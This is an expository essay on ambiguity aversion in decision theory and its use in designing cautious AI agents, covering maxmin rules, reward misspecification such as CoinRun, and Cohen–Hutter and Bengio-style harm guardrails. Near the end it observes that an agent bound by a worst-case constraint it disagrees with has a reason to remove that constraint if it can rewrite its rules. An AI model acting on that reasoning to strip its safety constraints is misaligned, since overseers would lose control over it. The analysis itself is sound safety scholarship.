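# Should an artificial agent be averse to ambiguity?

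## Background: what ambiguity aversion is and how an agent would have it

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for acts whose outcomes have known probabilities over acts whose outcomes have unknown probabilities. Economists and philosophers have studied it since the 1960s, mostly as a trait of people. More recently, AI researchers have asked whether machines should have it too. The question arises for any agent that learned its goals from a limited set of training situations and then meets a situation where that training leaves unclear what it should aim for. Its designer can have it act on a best guess or treat the lack of any good basis for a guess as a reason for caution.

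### Risk and ambiguity

A spin of a roulette wheel is uncertain, but anyone can work out the odds. Decision theorists call this kind of uncertainty risk. Ambiguity is uncertainty for which the agent has no single well-grounded probability. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) gives an example. John and Lisa, both seventy-year-old smokers, enter the same kind of medical data into five online calculators to find their ten-year risk of heart disease. The results range from 25% to 53% for John and from 11% to 27% for Lisa. The estimates differ because the researchers who built the calculators chose different variables, databases and statistical techniques. John and Lisa have no obvious way to decide which calculator to trust or how to average the results, and whether an insurance policy is worth buying may depend on which estimate they use.

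Ambiguity is also called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished calculable "risk" from "uncertainty". John Maynard Keynes drew a similar distinction and counted the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead as uncertain. The label is slightly misleading because, as Elga and Gustafsson (2026) point out in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Knight credited people with what amount to precise subjective probabilities even in the cases he called uncertain. Their own account requires only that the evidence about one proposition be less ambiguous than the evidence about another, so it needs no sharp line and allows for the view that nearly all evidence is ambiguous to some degree.

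Disliking ambiguity is different from disliking risk. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind paper, illustrates the difference with a game in which the player draws a marble from one of two boxes. Suppose the left box always pays zero, while the right box pays zero on average, with some marbles worth more and some less. A risk-averse player chooses the left box to avoid the spread. A player who dislikes only ambiguity has no preference, because it knows all the chances and payoffs. If the values of the marbles in the right box are then hidden, the ambiguity-averse player chooses the left box.

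### Expected utility, and a preference it cannot produce

In the standard theory of rational choice there is no place for that last move. An agent that follows the standard theory has one probability distribution p over the possible states of the world and a utility function u that scores results. It values each act by the average

$$EU(a) = \sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s)$$

and picks the act with the highest average. The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that any agent whose preferences satisfy a short list of plausible-looking axioms behaves as if it were doing this. Where nobody supplies the probabilities, the agent uses its own. The theorem guarantees that some probability distribution fits the agent's choices. As Gilboa and Marinacci complain, it gives no guidance on which distribution to adopt.

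Elga and Gustafsson give a medical example of a preference such an agent cannot have. A patient must undergo one of three procedures, each of which will either cure or kill. Doctors have studied one of them in depth, and its chance of success is exactly 50%. The other two are new. Exactly one of them would work, but nobody has any idea how likely either is to be that one. A patient who prefers the studied procedure to each of the new ones is ambiguity-averse.

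An agent that maximises expected utility using a single probability cannot have this preference. Let p be the probability that the first new procedure is the one that works. The second then works with probability 1 − p, and at least one of these probabilities is 50% or more. So the agent must rate at least one new procedure at least as highly as the studied one, whereas the patient rates both lower.

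In general, an agent is ambiguity-averse if it prefers betting on an event of known probability to betting on an ambiguous event, and also prefers betting against the known-probability event to betting against the ambiguous one. The definition requires both preferences because an agent with only the first might simply think the ambiguous event is less likely, in which case it should prefer to bet against that event. Daniel Ellsberg made this pattern famous in 1961 with bets on balls drawn from urns.

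### The maxmin rule

How could an agent come to choose this way? The best-known answer comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that reached its published form in 1989. A prior is the set of probabilities an agent starts from before it learns anything, and their suggestion was that someone facing an urn of unknown contents has too little information to form one. Such a person considers a whole set of priors and values each bet by its lowest expected utility over the set. Write C for the set of candidates. The maxmin rule is then to choose the act a that achieves

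$$\max_a\ \min_{c \in C}\ E_c[u(a)]$$

where E_c[u(a)] is the expected utility of a if candidate c is correct.

In the patient example, let a cure be worth 1 and death 0. Suppose the first new procedure's chance of success ranges from 30% to 70% across the candidates. The second succeeds exactly when the first would fail, so both have a worst expected value of 0.3. The studied procedure has an expected value of 0.5 under every candidate, so the patient chooses it.

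A maxmin agent averages over outcomes within each candidate probability distribution and takes the minimum only across candidates, so it does not simply assume the worst possible outcome. If every candidate gives a bridge a one-in-a-million chance of collapse, the agent weights the collapse at one in a million and will drive across. It becomes too cautious when some candidate gives the collapse a high probability, so its behavior depends heavily on who chose the candidates and how.

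Gilboa and Schmeidler also showed which axiom of expected utility must be weakened to get this rule. The independence axiom says that if an agent prefers act f to act g, it must still prefer f when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with any third act h. They kept this requirement only for an h that gives the same result in every state. They added an axiom of uncertainty aversion, which says that an agent indifferent between f and g must find a mixture of the two at least as good as either. A mixture can be better because it hedges. If the patient tosses a fair coin to choose between the two new procedures, the chance of a cure is ½p + ½(1 − p), which is one half whatever p is, so the ambiguity disappears. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that an agent satisfies these two axioms and some routine ones if and only if it behaves as if it had a set of probability distributions and maximised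 the minimum expected utility over that set. Maxmin is the clearest form of ambiguity aversion, but there are softer rules, such as the "variational preferences" that Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025) describe in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, where less plausible distributions carry a penalty that limits their influence.

An engineer can build ambiguity aversion into a machine fairly directly. In Grau-Moya and colleagues' set-up, the agent has several priors over models of the world and values each action by the prior that makes it look worst. They also mention an agent that, instead of calculating a worst case, falls back on a fixed default policy, such as stopping, when it has too many candidate priors. In their experiments, the set of candidates is an ensemble of agents whose members tend to agree about familiar situations and disagree about new ones.

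In that design, ambiguity is temporary. As observations come in, the priors grow more alike, the minimum over them matters less, and in the limit the agent maximises expected utility. This holds for facts that the agent can keep observing, but it is much less clear that it holds for what the agent is supposed to want.

### How one learned reward comes to have several extensions

Engineers often train an agent by giving it a reward, a number that scores how well it did, in many example situations. But different reward functions can agree on all the examples. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) argue in *Concept Extrapolation* that this happens because human concepts, apart from mathematical ones, label bundles of features that usually occur together but can occur separately. For example, people once defined death as the stopping of the heart, which was easy to check and coincided with everything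 else that matters about dying. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and restart it, so a police AI that used the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons.

They use the term "value splintering" for cases where a concept that the agent's reward depends on stops having a single clear meaning. One of their examples is CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent earns its reward by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When experimenters moved it, the trained agents tended to run past it and continue to the right. "Reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" had earned identical scores throughout training, and the agents learned one of these goals without any sign that there had been an alternative. An ambiguity-averse agent would have to consider both goals, so it needs a way to notice that there are two.

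An agent trained to make people happy is a case closer to what people worry about. Suppose that in every training situation, people smile when they feel happy and at no other time. A reward function that counts smiles and one that counts felt happiness then give the same results on the training data, but they differ outside it. A person with paralysed facial muscles can be happy without smiling, and an agent with enough power over its surroundings can find ways to produce smiles that have nothing to do with how anyone feels.

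A *reward extension* is a way of applying the trained reward to situations that the training did not settle. More data of the same kind will not help the agent choose between the smile reading and the happiness reading, since both fit all of it perfectly. Data from a case where the two readings give different rewards would help, and so might an answer from a human, if the agent stops to ask.

### A choice between two readings

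Suppose the agent can now choose among three acts. Act X is a treatment that fixes a smile on people's faces but leaves them miserable. Act Y makes people content but stiffens their faces, so they look glum. The default action D, which is to leave things as they are or ask a human first, does a little good on either reading.

| Act | Smile reading | Happiness reading | Worst case | Average at equal weights |
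|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| Y | −4 | 10 | −4 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A human sees at once that Y beats X. The agent has only its training data, on which the two readings are level.

Here the candidate set contains two reward functions instead of a range of probabilities, but the maxmin rule works the same way. The worst cases for X, Y and D are −4, −4 and 2, so a maxmin agent chooses D. An agent that gives each reading a weight of one half values X and Y at 3 and D at 2, so it is indifferent between X and Y and prefers either to D.

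An expected-utility agent would not choose D under any other prior over the two readings either. With weight p on the smile reading, X is worth 14p − 4 and Y is worth 10 − 14p. The larger of these never drops below 3, the value both take when p is one half. The maxmin agent, however, can choose D without being wholly ignorant of the probabilities. If its candidates are all the weights between 0.4 and 0.6, X and Y each have a worst value of 1.6, so it still chooses D.

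A fair coin toss between X and Y has an expected value of 3 on both readings, so it removes the ambiguity, as the coin did for the patient. A maxmin agent that could bind itself to the toss would prefer it to D. The example assumes that the agent cannot do this and must pick X, Y or D outright.

### What "rational" could mean here

Is it rational for the agent to choose D? People who argue about this often have different questions in mind.

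One standard for judging ambiguity aversion is whether the agent's choices are consistent. Gilboa (2014), in *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm*, recounts how economists in the early twentieth century reduced rationality to consistency, so that a rational person could want anything as long as their choices fitted together. By this standard ambiguity aversion seems irrational, since it violates what Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, call the key rationality axioms. Elga and Gustafsson make the same objection when they argue that ambiguity-averse agents will, under general conditions, give up for no gain something they could have kept without sacrificing anything.

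A designer is more likely to ask whether the agent achieves what the designer wants. Grau-Moya and colleagues have this in mind when they ask in what circumstances sensitivity to ambiguity is beneficial. Coherence does not guarantee that the agent will do what the designer wants. An agent that is certain of the smile reading will choose X every time, and its choices may be perfectly consistent, but if the designer wanted people to feel happy, each choice does harm. An agent that always chooses D avoids the harm but forgoes the 10 that Y would have brought.

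An agent that is averse to ambiguity may or may not keep that attitude on reflection. Gilboa calls a way of behaving irrational for a person if an analysis of their own choices, with no new facts added, would embarrass them. He expects most people to be embarrassed to learn that the mere wording of a problem swayed them, but not to learn that they play chess imperfectly. For a machine, the nearest substitute for embarrassment is probably whether the agent would change its decision rule if it were shown such an analysis and free to rewrite the rule. Gilboa admits that people who aren't intelligent enough to follow the criticism would pass his test. A machine would also pass if its designer had made the rule impossible to change, so the test is informative only for agents that can understand the objection and act on it.

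The same agent can meet one of these standards and fail another. Gilboa and Marinacci write that admitting ignorance is more rational than pretending to know. They know that a person who admits ignorance may violate Savage's axioms, but they think a careful person could look at the violation and be untroubled by it.

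## Deciding what the set of candidates stands for

An agent needs a set of candidates before it can apply the maxmin rule, and a designer can supply one in at least three ways. The designer can give the agent an ordinary prior, let it learn, and have it keep the candidates that still seem probable. The designer can also calculate which distributions fit a body of data well enough to include. Or the designer can write the set down as a safety requirement that holds regardless of what the agent later learns.

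These methods can produce the same set, but it still matters which one the designer used, because the set may express what the agent thinks or be a limit the designer has placed on what the agent does. People who argue about ambiguity aversion often don't say which they mean, and some of the best-known objections work against only one.

### Keeping the most probable models

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent that learns its candidates. The candidates are world-models, each of which gives probabilities for the agent's next observation and reward, given the history so far and the agent's action. The agent starts with a countable collection of models, gives each a prior weight above zero, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule to form its posterior.

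At every step the agent ranks the models by posterior weight and keeps the top ones until together they hold more than a share β of the total. If four models have weights 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05, an agent with β = 0.8 keeps two of them and an agent with β = 0.9 keeps three. It then looks for the policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the best worst case over the models it kept:

$$\pi^{\beta} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^{\beta}} V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

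Here M^β is the set of models it kept, and V is the expected reward from following policy π if model ν is correct, with later rewards counting for less.

An agent that always plans for the worst has little reason to try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter gave it a mentor, either a human or a policy that the designers already trust. At each step, the agent samples one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its posterior, then calculates the reward that mentor would collect in that world. The mentor picks the action if this reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

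Cohen and Hutter proved that in the long run the agent's policy gets at least as much reward as the mentor's, while the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor rather than just copy it. In one of their examples, heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives ½, and the mentor chooses between them by flipping a fair coin. However high β is, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

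Their safety theorem is about events that have never happened. Take any such event E, and let μ be the true environment. Now consider a model μ_E that matches μ exactly until E happens, after which it predicts zero reward forever. As long as E hasn't happened, μ and μ_E have predicted everything equally well, so no evidence can lower the weight of one relative to the other. If β is high enough, μ_E stays in the set, and any plan that starts by causing E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then picks another plan or, if every plan is worth zero, calls the mentor. The probability that the agent is never the one to cause E for the first time is at least

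$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

where w(μ_E) is the prior weight of that model. The designers never have to describe E, or even think of it.

This strong result depends on strong assumptions. The true environment must be in the agent's collection. (Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of agents that reason with sets of incomplete models, tries to avoid this assumption.) The collection must also contain a μ_E for every event the designers might worry about, which Cohen and Hutter arrange by including every model that runs within some limit on time and memory. The agent's actual rewards must always stay above some small positive number. The agent also needs far more computing power than anyone has, unless its models are very simple.

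The required β can also be very close to 1. Suppose μ_E starts with a thousandth of the weight of μ. Cohen and Hutter point out that practice under the mentor's control can raise the weight of the truth, but the ratio between the two models stays fixed, so the weight of μ_E never gets much above 0.001. A 99% guarantee then requires a β of about 0.99999. With β at 0.95, the formula gives a negative number, so there is no guarantee.

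Calling this agent ignorant of the probabilities is also odd. Unlike Gilboa and Schmeidler's person in front of the urn, it has a prior and a posterior and could average over all its models, but its designers have told it to use the worst of the most probable ones instead. If they raise β from 0.9 to 0.99, the set grows even though the agent considers each model as probable as before. The set therefore depends on both the agent's beliefs, which the posterior represents, and the designers' caution, which β measures.

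### Bounding harm instead of reward

Later work applied the worst case more narrowly. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) proposed a guardrail that blocks an action if its probability of causing harm is too high. They explain the idea with a committee of equally wise people, one of whom has the correct theory of the world, though nobody knows which. The average of their estimates of harm may be too low, because the others can outweigh the member who is right, but the highest estimate can't be below the correct one.

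Since real theories aren't equally plausible, Bengio and colleagues keep a theory only if its posterior weight is at least α times the combined weight of all theories ranked at or above it. A smaller α means a larger set. They prove that if α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, the true theory stays in the set at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it does, the highest harm estimate in the set is at least the true probability of harm. The guarantee also holds when conditions change, but again only if the agent initially gave the true theory some weight.

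They tested this on a game with ten actions, in which a hidden string of ten zeros and ones determined the average reward of each action. Any reward above a certain threshold caused an explosion that ended the episode. There are 1,024 possible strings, all equally likely at the start, so their theorem requires an α below about 0.00005 for a 95% guarantee. With α close to zero, the guardrail blocked nearly every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to one, it blocked almost nothing and the agent died often. At values in between, it performed sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than a guardrail that averaged the probability of harm over the posterior.

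That result gives little support to planning for the worst case. But the test favored averaging, because the experimenters drew the hidden string from the same uniform distribution that the agent used as its prior. It would be more interesting to test an agent with a badly chosen prior.

Taking the worst case is easily confused with merely keeping several theories in mind. In *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, a talk on the same approach, the speaker imagines a robot in front of two doors. On one theory, people die if it goes left and it gets cake if it goes right. On the other, it gets cake if it goes left and nothing happens if it goes right. A robot that had settled on the second theory would go left, while one that keeps both in mind goes right. But an expected-utility robot that gives each theory a weight of one half will also go right, provided that deaths count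 for much more than cake. So the example is a good argument against throwing theories away, but it doesn't show that the robot should be averse to ambiguity. The speaker then proposes a simple rule that also averages over theories, blocking an action when its average probability of harm passes a threshold.

### Getting the set from data, or writing it down

A designer who has plenty of data and no prior can use a confidence region, the set of distributions that a sample doesn't rule out at a chosen confidence level. Suppose doctors have tried a new procedure on 100 patients and cured 50. The usual 95% region for its success rate runs from about 40% to 60%, so a maxmin agent values the procedure at 0.4. If they have cured 5,000 out of 10,000, the region runs from about 49% to 51%, and the agent treats the procedure almost the same as one with known odds.

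Engineers do something similar in distributionally robust optimisation. As Bariletto and colleagues describe it, ordinary machine learning minimises the average loss on the sample, as if the sample were the true distribution. The robust version minimises the highest average loss over a chosen set of distributions, because the sample only approximates the true one.

The data still don't determine the whole set, since someone has to choose the 95% level. At 99%, the region for the first 100 patients widens to roughly 37% to 63%, even though the data are the same. The method also needs data that bear on the question. Any region built from the training data will contain both the smile reading and the happiness reading, since those data can't separate them. A posterior does no better, since its weights on the two readings would come entirely from a prior that may have no basis.

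The designer could instead stipulate the set. For example, the designer might instruct the agent to treat both readings as possible until a particular person rules one of them out. Engineers do much the same thing when they design a bridge for a load heavier than any they expect. That load is a requirement, not a forecast, so it would be a mistake to criticise it as inaccurate.

Real designs can mix these methods. Cohen and Hutter's agent learns, but they chose its collection of models partly based on which events designers would like to avoid. Some of the models predict that reward will drop to zero forever after any unprecedented event. Hardly anyone thinks this will really happen, but the models are included because they keep the agent away from such events.

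### Why choices don't reveal which kind of set it is

Working out what the set means from the agent's choices is harder than it looks, as economists have found with people.

In an experiment by Fox and Tversky, pedestrians in Berkeley were willing to pay about $41 on average for a pair of complementary bets on the temperature in San Francisco, and about $25 for a similar pair on Istanbul. They might have paid less for Istanbul because they knew less about its weather, or because they strongly disliked even a little ignorance. *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude* (Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, 2002) recounts the experiment and sets out to separate these two explanations.

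They begin with the preferences that hedging can't disturb. The agent *unambiguously* prefers act f to act g if it still prefers f after mixing both, in any proportion, with any third act. They prove that for a broad class of agents there is exactly one closed, convex set C of probability distributions such that f is unambiguously better than g whenever f has at least as high an expected utility under every member of C. The size of C is their measure of how much ambiguity the agent perceives. They then show that the value of any act whose expected utility varies over C has the form

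$$a\,\min_{P \in C} E_P[u(f)] + (1-a)\,\max_{P \in C} E_P[u(f)]$$

where a is a number between 0 and 1 that measures aversion and can differ between acts. Maxmin is the case where a is always 1, so it is the most ambiguity-averse way to respond to a given C.

This separation doesn't show how uncertain or how averse to ambiguity the agent really is. In the example of the patient's new medical procedure, agent A is the maxmin agent from before, with candidates from 30% to 70%, and values the procedure at 0.3. Agent B has candidates from 10% to 90%, but gives the worst case a weight of three quarters and the best case one quarter, so it also values the procedure at 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.3. The two agents assign the same value to every bet on whether the procedure works, so Ghirardato and colleagues' method must give both the same C, which is A's range of 30% to 70%. The method therefore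 describes B as less uncertain and more averse than B really is.

Ghirardato and colleagues attach no objective meaning to the set C, and they note that an agent that notices ambiguity but ignores it will look as though it perceives none. In the abstract of the published version (2004), they call the set a representation of the ambiguity that the agent "may perceive".

The problem is worse in a maxmin agent because the set is the only thing that can vary. Bariletto and colleagues note that a larger set can mean either that the agent has less information or that it is more cautious. But the designer of a machine doesn't have to infer everything from its choices. Anyone who reads the code of Cohen and Hutter's agent can see that the posterior and β are separate quantities. But if an agent has learned its caution in training and stores it somewhere in a large neural network, the designer may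 have to rely on the agent's choices, as an economist does with people.

### Can a set of priors be a belief?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) argue in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* that the set of candidates can't be what the agent believes, at least in the sense in which economists use "believes".

Al-Najjar and Weinstein's argument is about how beliefs change. In Savage's theory, an agent's probabilities change only in response to facts, and they are consistent over time, so the agent will do the same thing whether it makes a complete plan at the start or waits for news, updates by Bayes' rule and then decides. They think these properties entitle us to call the probabilities beliefs, rather than just the part of a formula that is left once the utilities are removed.

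One argument is that an agent with a set of priors can't, in general, both respond only to facts and keep to the plan it judged best at the start. If it updates every prior by Bayes' rule, it responds only to facts but may drop that plan. Some theorists have tried to keep the agent to its plan by letting it discard whichever priors would make it change its mind.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein show what this can involve, using an urn with 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in an unknown proportion. In their example, the agent can reach two decision points having learned only that the ball isn't yellow. To stick to its plan at one of them, the agent has to discard every prior that gave red a probability below 1/6. It then puts the probability of red between 1/3 and 2/3. At the other point, it discards no priors and puts the probability between 0 and 2/3. The points differ only in how much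 money the agent has already spent and what a yellow ball would have paid, neither of which is evidence about whether the ball is red.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein ask what the agent is supposed to be unsure of. On a strict subjectivist view there are no true probabilities, so the agent's prior cannot be wrong. They find the mathematician Émile Borel's idea more sensible, that the true probability is the one the best-informed people would agree on. But then caution is reasonable only when someone else knows more, and they would rather model that situation as a game between the agent and the better-informed party than treat caution as a matter of taste.

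Mukerji (2009), in *Foundations of Ambiguity and Economic Modelling*, replies mainly that many of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's arguments don't apply to quite a few of the newer models of ambiguity. They had claimed to cover every model that relaxes the sure-thing principle, keeps the rest of Savage's framework and treats the attitude to ambiguity as a taste. (Under the sure-thing principle, if two acts give the same result when an event happens, that result should not affect the choice between them.) Mukerji also thinks that they focus too much on Ellsberg's examples, and that these aren't the best place to see why a reasonable agent might want to be sensitive to ambiguity. The point about newer models is less useful to a designer who wants plain maxmin, a rule from the 1980s.

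Ghirardato and colleagues' work suggests another reply. The unambiguous preferences that they derive from an agent's choices obey the sure-thing principle. The agent breaks it only when it ranks acts that the members of C rank differently. So one could say that C is an incomplete belief, and that the trouble comes from how the agent chooses between acts that this belief leaves unranked. I think this is a fair defence of calling C a belief, but it doesn't make the agent stick to its plans.

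### Telling a belief from a constraint

A designer who isn't sure which kind of set an agent has can ask a few practical questions about it.

If the set of candidates represents a belief, it has to respond to evidence. When a human tells the agent that the point was to make people happy, the agent should drop the smile reading or move most of its weight elsewhere. If the set is instead a stipulated requirement, the agent may have to keep that reading until the right person approves removing it. Cohen and Hutter's agent falls in between. They prove that all the models it keeps eventually predict correctly what will happen under the policy it follows, but models that differ only about things it has never done can stay in the set forever.

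Even an agent that is trying to believe the truth sometimes can't decide between candidates on the evidence. Bengio and colleagues compare the theory that a signal marks harm that has occurred with the theory that it marks harm the system has recorded. As long as the recording works, both theories predict the same data, so their relative weights never change. A set that doesn't shrink may therefore be a constraint, or it may be a belief about something on which the data provide no evidence.

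Who may change the set of candidates depends on what it stands for. If it represents a belief, nobody should change it just because a different belief would be convenient. If it is a constraint on the agent, a designer may loosen it for convenience, for example because the agent keeps interrupting people with questions. The agent itself should not have that power, because the constraint would then no longer limit what it does.

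**Would the agent bet according to the set?** One test is to offer the agent a ticket that pays 1 if the designer later confirms the happiness reading. If the agent uses maxmin and believes only that the probability is between 0.4 and 0.6, it will pay up to 0.4 for the ticket and want at least 0.6 to sell one. If it is 95% confident of the happiness reading but has orders to guard against both readings, it will pay up to 0.95, provided those orders don't cover bets. If they do, it will bet as though it knew much less, and the test can't show whether the set represents its beliefs or its orders.

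**Does the agent report the set as its opinion?** Suppose two agents are asked how likely the happiness reading is. One answers "somewhere between 40% and 60%", and the other answers "about 95%, but I have to allow for the alternative". The second answer is more useful to a person deciding whether to override the agent. When α is small, the figure that Bengio and colleagues' guardrail gives for an action tends to be well above the true probability of harm. That is fine for a safety margin, but it would mislead a user who took it for the system's best estimate.

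### What each kind of set has to answer for

If the set is a belief, it has to be accurate, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein's argument applies in full. An agent that can't name one probability would also have to know that the right range is 0.4 to 0.6 and not 0.39 to 0.61, which seems to require more precision than naming one probability does.

Neither objection weakens the case for a constraint much. A speed limit of 30 can be justified without proof that 31 is dangerous, and a requirement can include a reading that everyone thinks is false. But the designer then has to argue that agents with the requirement do better, by the designer's standards, than agents without it, and can't appeal to the agent's ignorance. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem here, since some simple theories may go on treating harmless actions as harmful however much data the agent collects. Money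 pumps are a problem for both kinds of set, because a money pump depends only on what the agent chooses.

A constraint can also require the agent to act against its own estimates. In the earlier choice between the treatment that makes people content but glum-looking (Y) and the cautious default (D), an agent that is 95% confident of the happiness reading expects Y to be worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 4, or 9.3, and D to be worth 2. If it must judge each option by its worst case over both readings, it chooses D and gives up 7.3 by its own estimate. An agent with a belief set of 0.4 to 0.6 also chooses D, but it has no single estimate that ranks Y above D. The constrained agent has such an estimate, so if it can rewrite its own rules, it has a reason to remove the constraint.

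## Judging whether Ellsberg's urns make the preference rational

The best-known case for ambiguity aversion comes from Ellsberg's urns. One urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A player picks a bet, then draws one ball. A winning bet pays 1 and a losing bet pays nothing.

| Bet on | Red ball | Black ball | Yellow ball | Lowest possible chance of winning |
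|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

The player chooses first between red and black, and then between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow". Most people choose red and then "black or yellow", as So8res reports in a post on the forum LessWrong.

No single probability fits both choices. Let b be the probability of black. Red has probability 1/3, so a player who strictly prefers red to black must have b below 1/3. Yellow has probability 2/3 − b, so "red or yellow" wins with probability 1 − b, while "black or yellow" wins with probability 2/3. The second preference therefore requires

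$$\tfrac{2}{3} > 1 - b, \quad\text{that is,}\quad b > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

which contradicts the first. Risk aversion can't rescue the player, because every bet has the same two possible payments and only the chance of getting the better one matters.

The maxmin rule produces both choices as long as the candidates for b, the proportion of black balls, fall on both sides of 1/3. If the candidates include every possible mix of balls, red has a worst case of 1/3 against 0 for black, and "black or yellow" has a worst case of 2/3 against 1/3 for "red or yellow". If the candidates range only from 0.30 to 0.37, the comparisons are 1/3 against 0.30 and 2/3 against 0.63, so the player still makes the same choices.

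### Savage's principle and Ellsberg's reply

The usual choices also break the sure-thing principle. If the ball is yellow, neither bet in the first pair pays and both bets in the second pair do, so yellow gives no reason to prefer either bet in a pair. If we ignore yellow, both pairs are the same choice between red and black, so a player who takes red the first time should take "red or yellow" the second time.

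In 1954, Savage gave the example of a businessman deciding whether to buy a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would. Savage concluded that he should buy without waiting for the result, and thought hardly any other principle of decision was so readily accepted. The same reasoning applies to the urn. Suppose the player could find out, before choosing, whether the ball was yellow. If it was, the two bets in a pair would pay the same. If it wasn't, it is hard to see why a payment for yellow, now impossible, should affect the choice between red and black.

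Savage knew that people break the principle, because he had done so himself when the economist Maurice Allais gave him choices between gambles with known odds. When he worked through the gambles again, he changed one answer and felt that he had corrected a mistake.

Ellsberg replied that the payment for yellow changes which bet has known odds. The number of black balls is unknown, but there are 60 black and yellow balls together, so paying on yellow as well gives the bet on black known odds and the bet on red unknown odds. This explains why a thoughtful player might treat the two pairs of bets differently, but it justifies doing so only if known odds are worth having for their own sake, which Savage's defenders deny.

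Ellsberg also reported that when he put such choices to people who knew the axioms well, some of them, including Savage, still wanted to break the sure-thing principle after thinking again. These people were not irrational by Gilboa's test, under which a choice is irrational if an analysis of it would embarrass the person who made it. But other experts kept to the principle, and the statistician Howard Raiffa felt both drawn to break it and guilty about doing so. A designer can't tell from this split which experts a machine should imitate.

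The pattern may also be less typical of ordinary choices than its fame suggests. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) compared people's choices under known and unknown probabilities and found them equally consistent with expected utility. Still, there was more for rival theories to explain when the probabilities were unknown, and individuals differed a lot.

### Reasons that don't involve ambiguity

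People may avoid an ambiguous bet for reasons that an expected-utility agent could share, such as suspicion of whoever offers it. So8res adds that some bets are less pleasant to hold. His example uses tennis matches devised by the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin. In one match, the players are equally good. In another, one player is far better, but the bettor doesn't know which. A bettor with a single prior gives each player a 50% chance in both matches, but most people would rather bet on the even one. Someone who bets on the uneven match may realize early on that their money is gone and still have to sit through a long defeat. If people avoid the bet for that reason, the unpleasantness belongs in the utility function.

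The same example shows that a single prior need not treat all uncertainty alike, despite the common complaint that it does. The bettor expects the first match to be close and the second to be one-sided. The two look the same only when the bet depends only on who wins.

Suppose a player facing Ellsberg's urn starts out thinking every number of black balls from 0 to 60 is equally likely, then draws a black ball and puts it back. The probability of black on the next draw rises from 1/3 to about 0.45, while the probability of red stays at 1/3. So a player with a single prior can recognise that the urn's composition is unknown, and learn about it, without being averse to ambiguity.

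A person may also avoid the urn with unknown odds for fear that losing on it will look like bad judgment rather than bad luck. An employee who must explain the loss to a manager has a good reason to care about this. A machine has no career to protect, so this gives a designer no reason to build the same aversion into it. If the designer worries about blame, it would be better to include the harm from blame in the utilities, where it can be compared with the benefits of acting.

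Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to risk and ambiguity can bring an evolutionary advantage, because other primates also distinguish the two, and patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, are less sensitive to both. That may be true, but a habit that helped animals in their surroundings could be useless to a machine in different ones. So8res also rightly warns against evolutionary stories that are easy to invent.

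### Raiffa's coin

Raiffa argued that a player can remove the ambiguity by flipping a coin. His argument is easiest to see in Ellsberg's two-urn experiment, which *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) reproduces from a 1985 paper by Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth. Urn 1 holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion, and Urn 2 holds 50 of each. Correctly guessing the colour of a ball drawn from the urn pays $100. Many people prefer Urn 2 whichever colour they have to bet on.

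Suppose the player tosses a fair coin and bets on red from Urn 1 if the coin lands heads and on black if it lands tails. Like the patient's toss between the two new procedures, this gives a one-half chance of winning whatever the urn contains. A player who is free to choose the colour can therefore turn Urn 1 into an even bet, and has no reason to pay extra for Urn 2.

Raiffa had a second argument, which applies to the three-colour urn. Consider two packages of bets, each settled by a coin toss:

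| Package | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | Red | Black or yellow |
| B | Black | Red or yellow |

Packages A and B offer the same chance of winning whatever the colour of the ball. If it is red, A wins on heads and B wins on tails, so each has a chance of one half. Each also has a chance of one half if the ball is black. If it is yellow, both win on tails and lose on heads. Yet a player with the usual preferences likes A's bet better whichever way the coin lands, so it seems the player must prefer A. It would be strange to pay anything to get A instead of B when their chances are the same for every ball.

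A defender of maxmin can reply that if the agent takes the worst case before the toss, both packages are worth one half and it is indifferent. It prefers A's bet only after the coin has landed. The defender then has to deny that an agent that would prefer A after heads, and also after tails, must prefer A beforehand. The defender can deny this consistently, but only by rejecting much the same reasoning that Savage applied to the businessman.

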